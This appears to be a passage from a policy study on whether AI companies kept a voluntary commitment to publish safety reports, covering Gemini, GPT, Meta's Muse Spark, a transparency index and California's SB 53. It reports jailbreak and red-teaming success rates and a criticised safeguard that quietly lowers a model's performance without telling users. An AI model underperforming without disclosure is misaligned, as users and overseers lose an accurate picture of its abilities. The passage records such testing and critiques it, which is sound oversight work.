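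Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as long, and the model was more clearly within the scope of the White House commitments. Google called it its most capable model yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes it as almost certainly covered by the commitments. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The model card published two weeks later was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

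Google also cited its policy of issuing technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025) in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. The detailed report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025), three months after the public first got the model. By August, British lawmakers were accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay.

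The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because commitment six covers public releases and the public was using Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the label were enough, a company could avoid reporting on a model for as long as it kept the label on. Transformer argued that the release broke Google's promise to the White House, and Google rejected such accusations as inaccurate. Google has a point about the wording, because it had never agreed to a date and did eventually publish a report, but Gemini's users had no report from Google for three weeks.

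### GPT-4.1 and the frontier

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate ...", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A month later, OpenAI added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

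Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what "current" means when applied to the frontier. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on some tests, particularly in programming, but OpenAI's reasoning models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stronger overall. If the frontier moves with each release, OpenAI did not have to publish a report. If the frontier stayed at GPT-4, the commitment covered GPT-4.1, and the missing report is the clearest breach of the six. OpenAI's explanation fits the first reading, which is at least as natural as the second.

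The exemption is still hard to justify to users, since a weaker model can have worse safeguards. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, which sells red-teaming, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, but without a system card users had little to compare them with.

OpenAI released some test scores for GPT-4.1 when it added the model to ChatGPT in May. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people, according to VentureBeat. Commitment six includes reporting adversarial test results like these, but OpenAI released them a month after developers had started building on the model.

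### Stronger versions of a documented model

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card covered only Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026; "SOTA" means state of the art) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's own results, Pro scored 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, against 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

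The two had noticed the problem by accident. They spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on an earlier Pro version instead of its Thinking counterpart and saw a large improvement. They then found that the earlier version had no system card either.

A correction added after readers objected says that Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that runs several attempts in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* likewise describes that generation's Pro version as a setting that uses more computing power. If Pro is the same model, a safety assessment of Thinking also covers Pro.

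That is a reasonable defence under commitment six, which calls for reports on a "model or system" but defines its scope in terms of models. If Pro is not a new model, OpenAI had already reported on the model behind it. But users buy the whole system, which was more capable than the card showed. OpenAI has recognised this problem before. It ran its biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version because the extra computing could raise the scores and the model was already near the company's "High" risk threshold. Its system card for GPT-5.5, released the next month, also covered the Pro version.

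Meta, by contrast, published a separate report for a similar feature, Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, in which several agents reason in parallel. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the mode may amplify existing capabilities but adds no qualitatively new risks. Readers can check that conclusion against Meta's tests, which was not possible for GPT-5.4 Pro.

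### Meta's fuller reports in 2026

Critics found Meta's April 2025 report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. A year later, on the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), in which it promised to report its risk assessments, test results, reasons for deployment and remaining limitations.

Meta's full *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 20 days after the model's launch, though Meta may have posted an earlier version at launch. If it didn't, users had to wait to learn that, before Meta added safeguards, the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as within "safe margins" on every severe risk measured, given how Meta was deploying it.

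The full report also includes adversarial results, which Wang and colleagues could not find for Llama 3.3. In one test, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. An outside red team found a handful of working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch. Meta published a comparison that makes its own model look worse, which is good evidence that it wasn't treating the report as marketing.

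Meta's own comparisons suggest that Muse Spark was not beyond the frontier of April 2026. If the frontier in the commitments advances as models improve, the commitments did not require Meta to publish a report on Muse Spark, but it published a long one.

Meta had its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) ready on release day. The report again discloses a "high risk" finding from before safeguards were applied. Willison's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) discussed the report that day, including what two copies of the model said when left to talk to each other.

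Google's reporting has also become more detailed. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A restricted launch is arguably not a "public release", so commitment six may not have applied. Google still produced the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the following month, with sections on CBRN threats, cybersecurity and independent outside testing.

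A long report can still leave things out. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. It also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. If this is right, the safeguard is the kind of limitation that commitment six was meant to bring to users' attention.

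### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored developers' transparency out of 100 in three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the study's method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

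Stanford researchers rewrote the indicators for the 2025 edition and scored thirteen companies, six of which had signed the White House commitments. They asked each company for a report on its own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not provide one, including Anthropic. The indicators cover the data and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

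| Company | Commitment six, end of 2024 (of 7) | Index 2024 (of 100) | Index 2025 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 6 | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 6 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 6 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 5 | 60 | 31 |

The 2025 index ranks the companies other than IBM in an order consistent with their scores on commitment six. This mildly supports the study, but five companies is a very small sample, and Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects.

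*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the same commercial explanation as the study for why developers disclose capabilities so readily. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

IBM's results differ most between the index and the study. It had the highest score in the index's history but lost a point on commitment six for publishing no evaluations of severe risks. Much of the index concerns training data, computing and the effects of a model after release. Commitment six mentions none of these, so a company can keep it while revealing almost nothing about how it built its model. This is also why the index's average is so much lower than the study's 64%.

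The fall since 2024 is harder to interpret. The new indicators may be more demanding, and the 2024 average had risen partly because companies disclosed new information in the reports they submitted. But a harder test doesn't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only two. Meta's drop is consistent with the complaints about its Llama 4 report. The index came out before Muse Spark, so it does not reflect Meta's more recent improvement.

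### Laws that now require reports

In April 2025, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to meet their commitments, lawmakers would have to enact requirements the companies couldn't avoid. California passed such a law that September, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

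SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they outperform rival models. A developer must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model no later than the day it is deployed. A system card can serve as the report.

| Commitment six | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Only basics such as supported languages and types of output |
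| Limitations | No general requirement |
| Appropriate uses | Intended uses |
| Inappropriate uses | General restrictions on use |
| Safety evaluations | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, from the largest developers |
| Societal risks | No requirement |
| Adversarial testing | Only as part of the catastrophic-risk assessments |

The law covers less than commitment six but is much stricter. It sets a deadline, which would have mattered for deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro if they were above the computing threshold. A company that removes sensitive information must generally describe and justify what it removed, while commitment six lets it remove information without saying so. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

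The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and this has already led to disputes. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked it. OpenAI had published a system card, which gave outsiders information they could use to challenge the release.

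A second dispute is about missing risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that assigned no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, says this broke California's AI safety law. OpenAI is "confident" that it complied, and points to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk.

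OpenAI's answer is reasonable for cyber and CBRN risks, which both frameworks cover, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover. Either OpenAI assessed that risk and left the assessment out of the card, or it skipped a step it had committed to. Commitment six would allow OpenAI to skip that step.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but doesn't take effect until January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require extensive documentation, but mostly for regulators and companies that build on the models. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, which isn't part of commitment six. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish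 summaries only where necessary.

Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable law. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so California's requirements may not last.

### Whether the laws end the promise

The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that SB 53 meets this condition for severe risks and permitted uses. The argument would be much weaker for fairness and bias, or ordinary limitations, because the law doesn't require reports on them. The EU's rules cover more topics, but a document that only a regulator can read is a poor substitute for one written for users. The clause also applies to all eight commitments together, which makes it harder to argue that a law on reporting ends them.

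Commitment six is therefore best read as still applying, even to the companies that SB 53 covers. The case is simpler for signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which have probably never trained a model above California's threshold. No American law has replaced most of their reporting promises.
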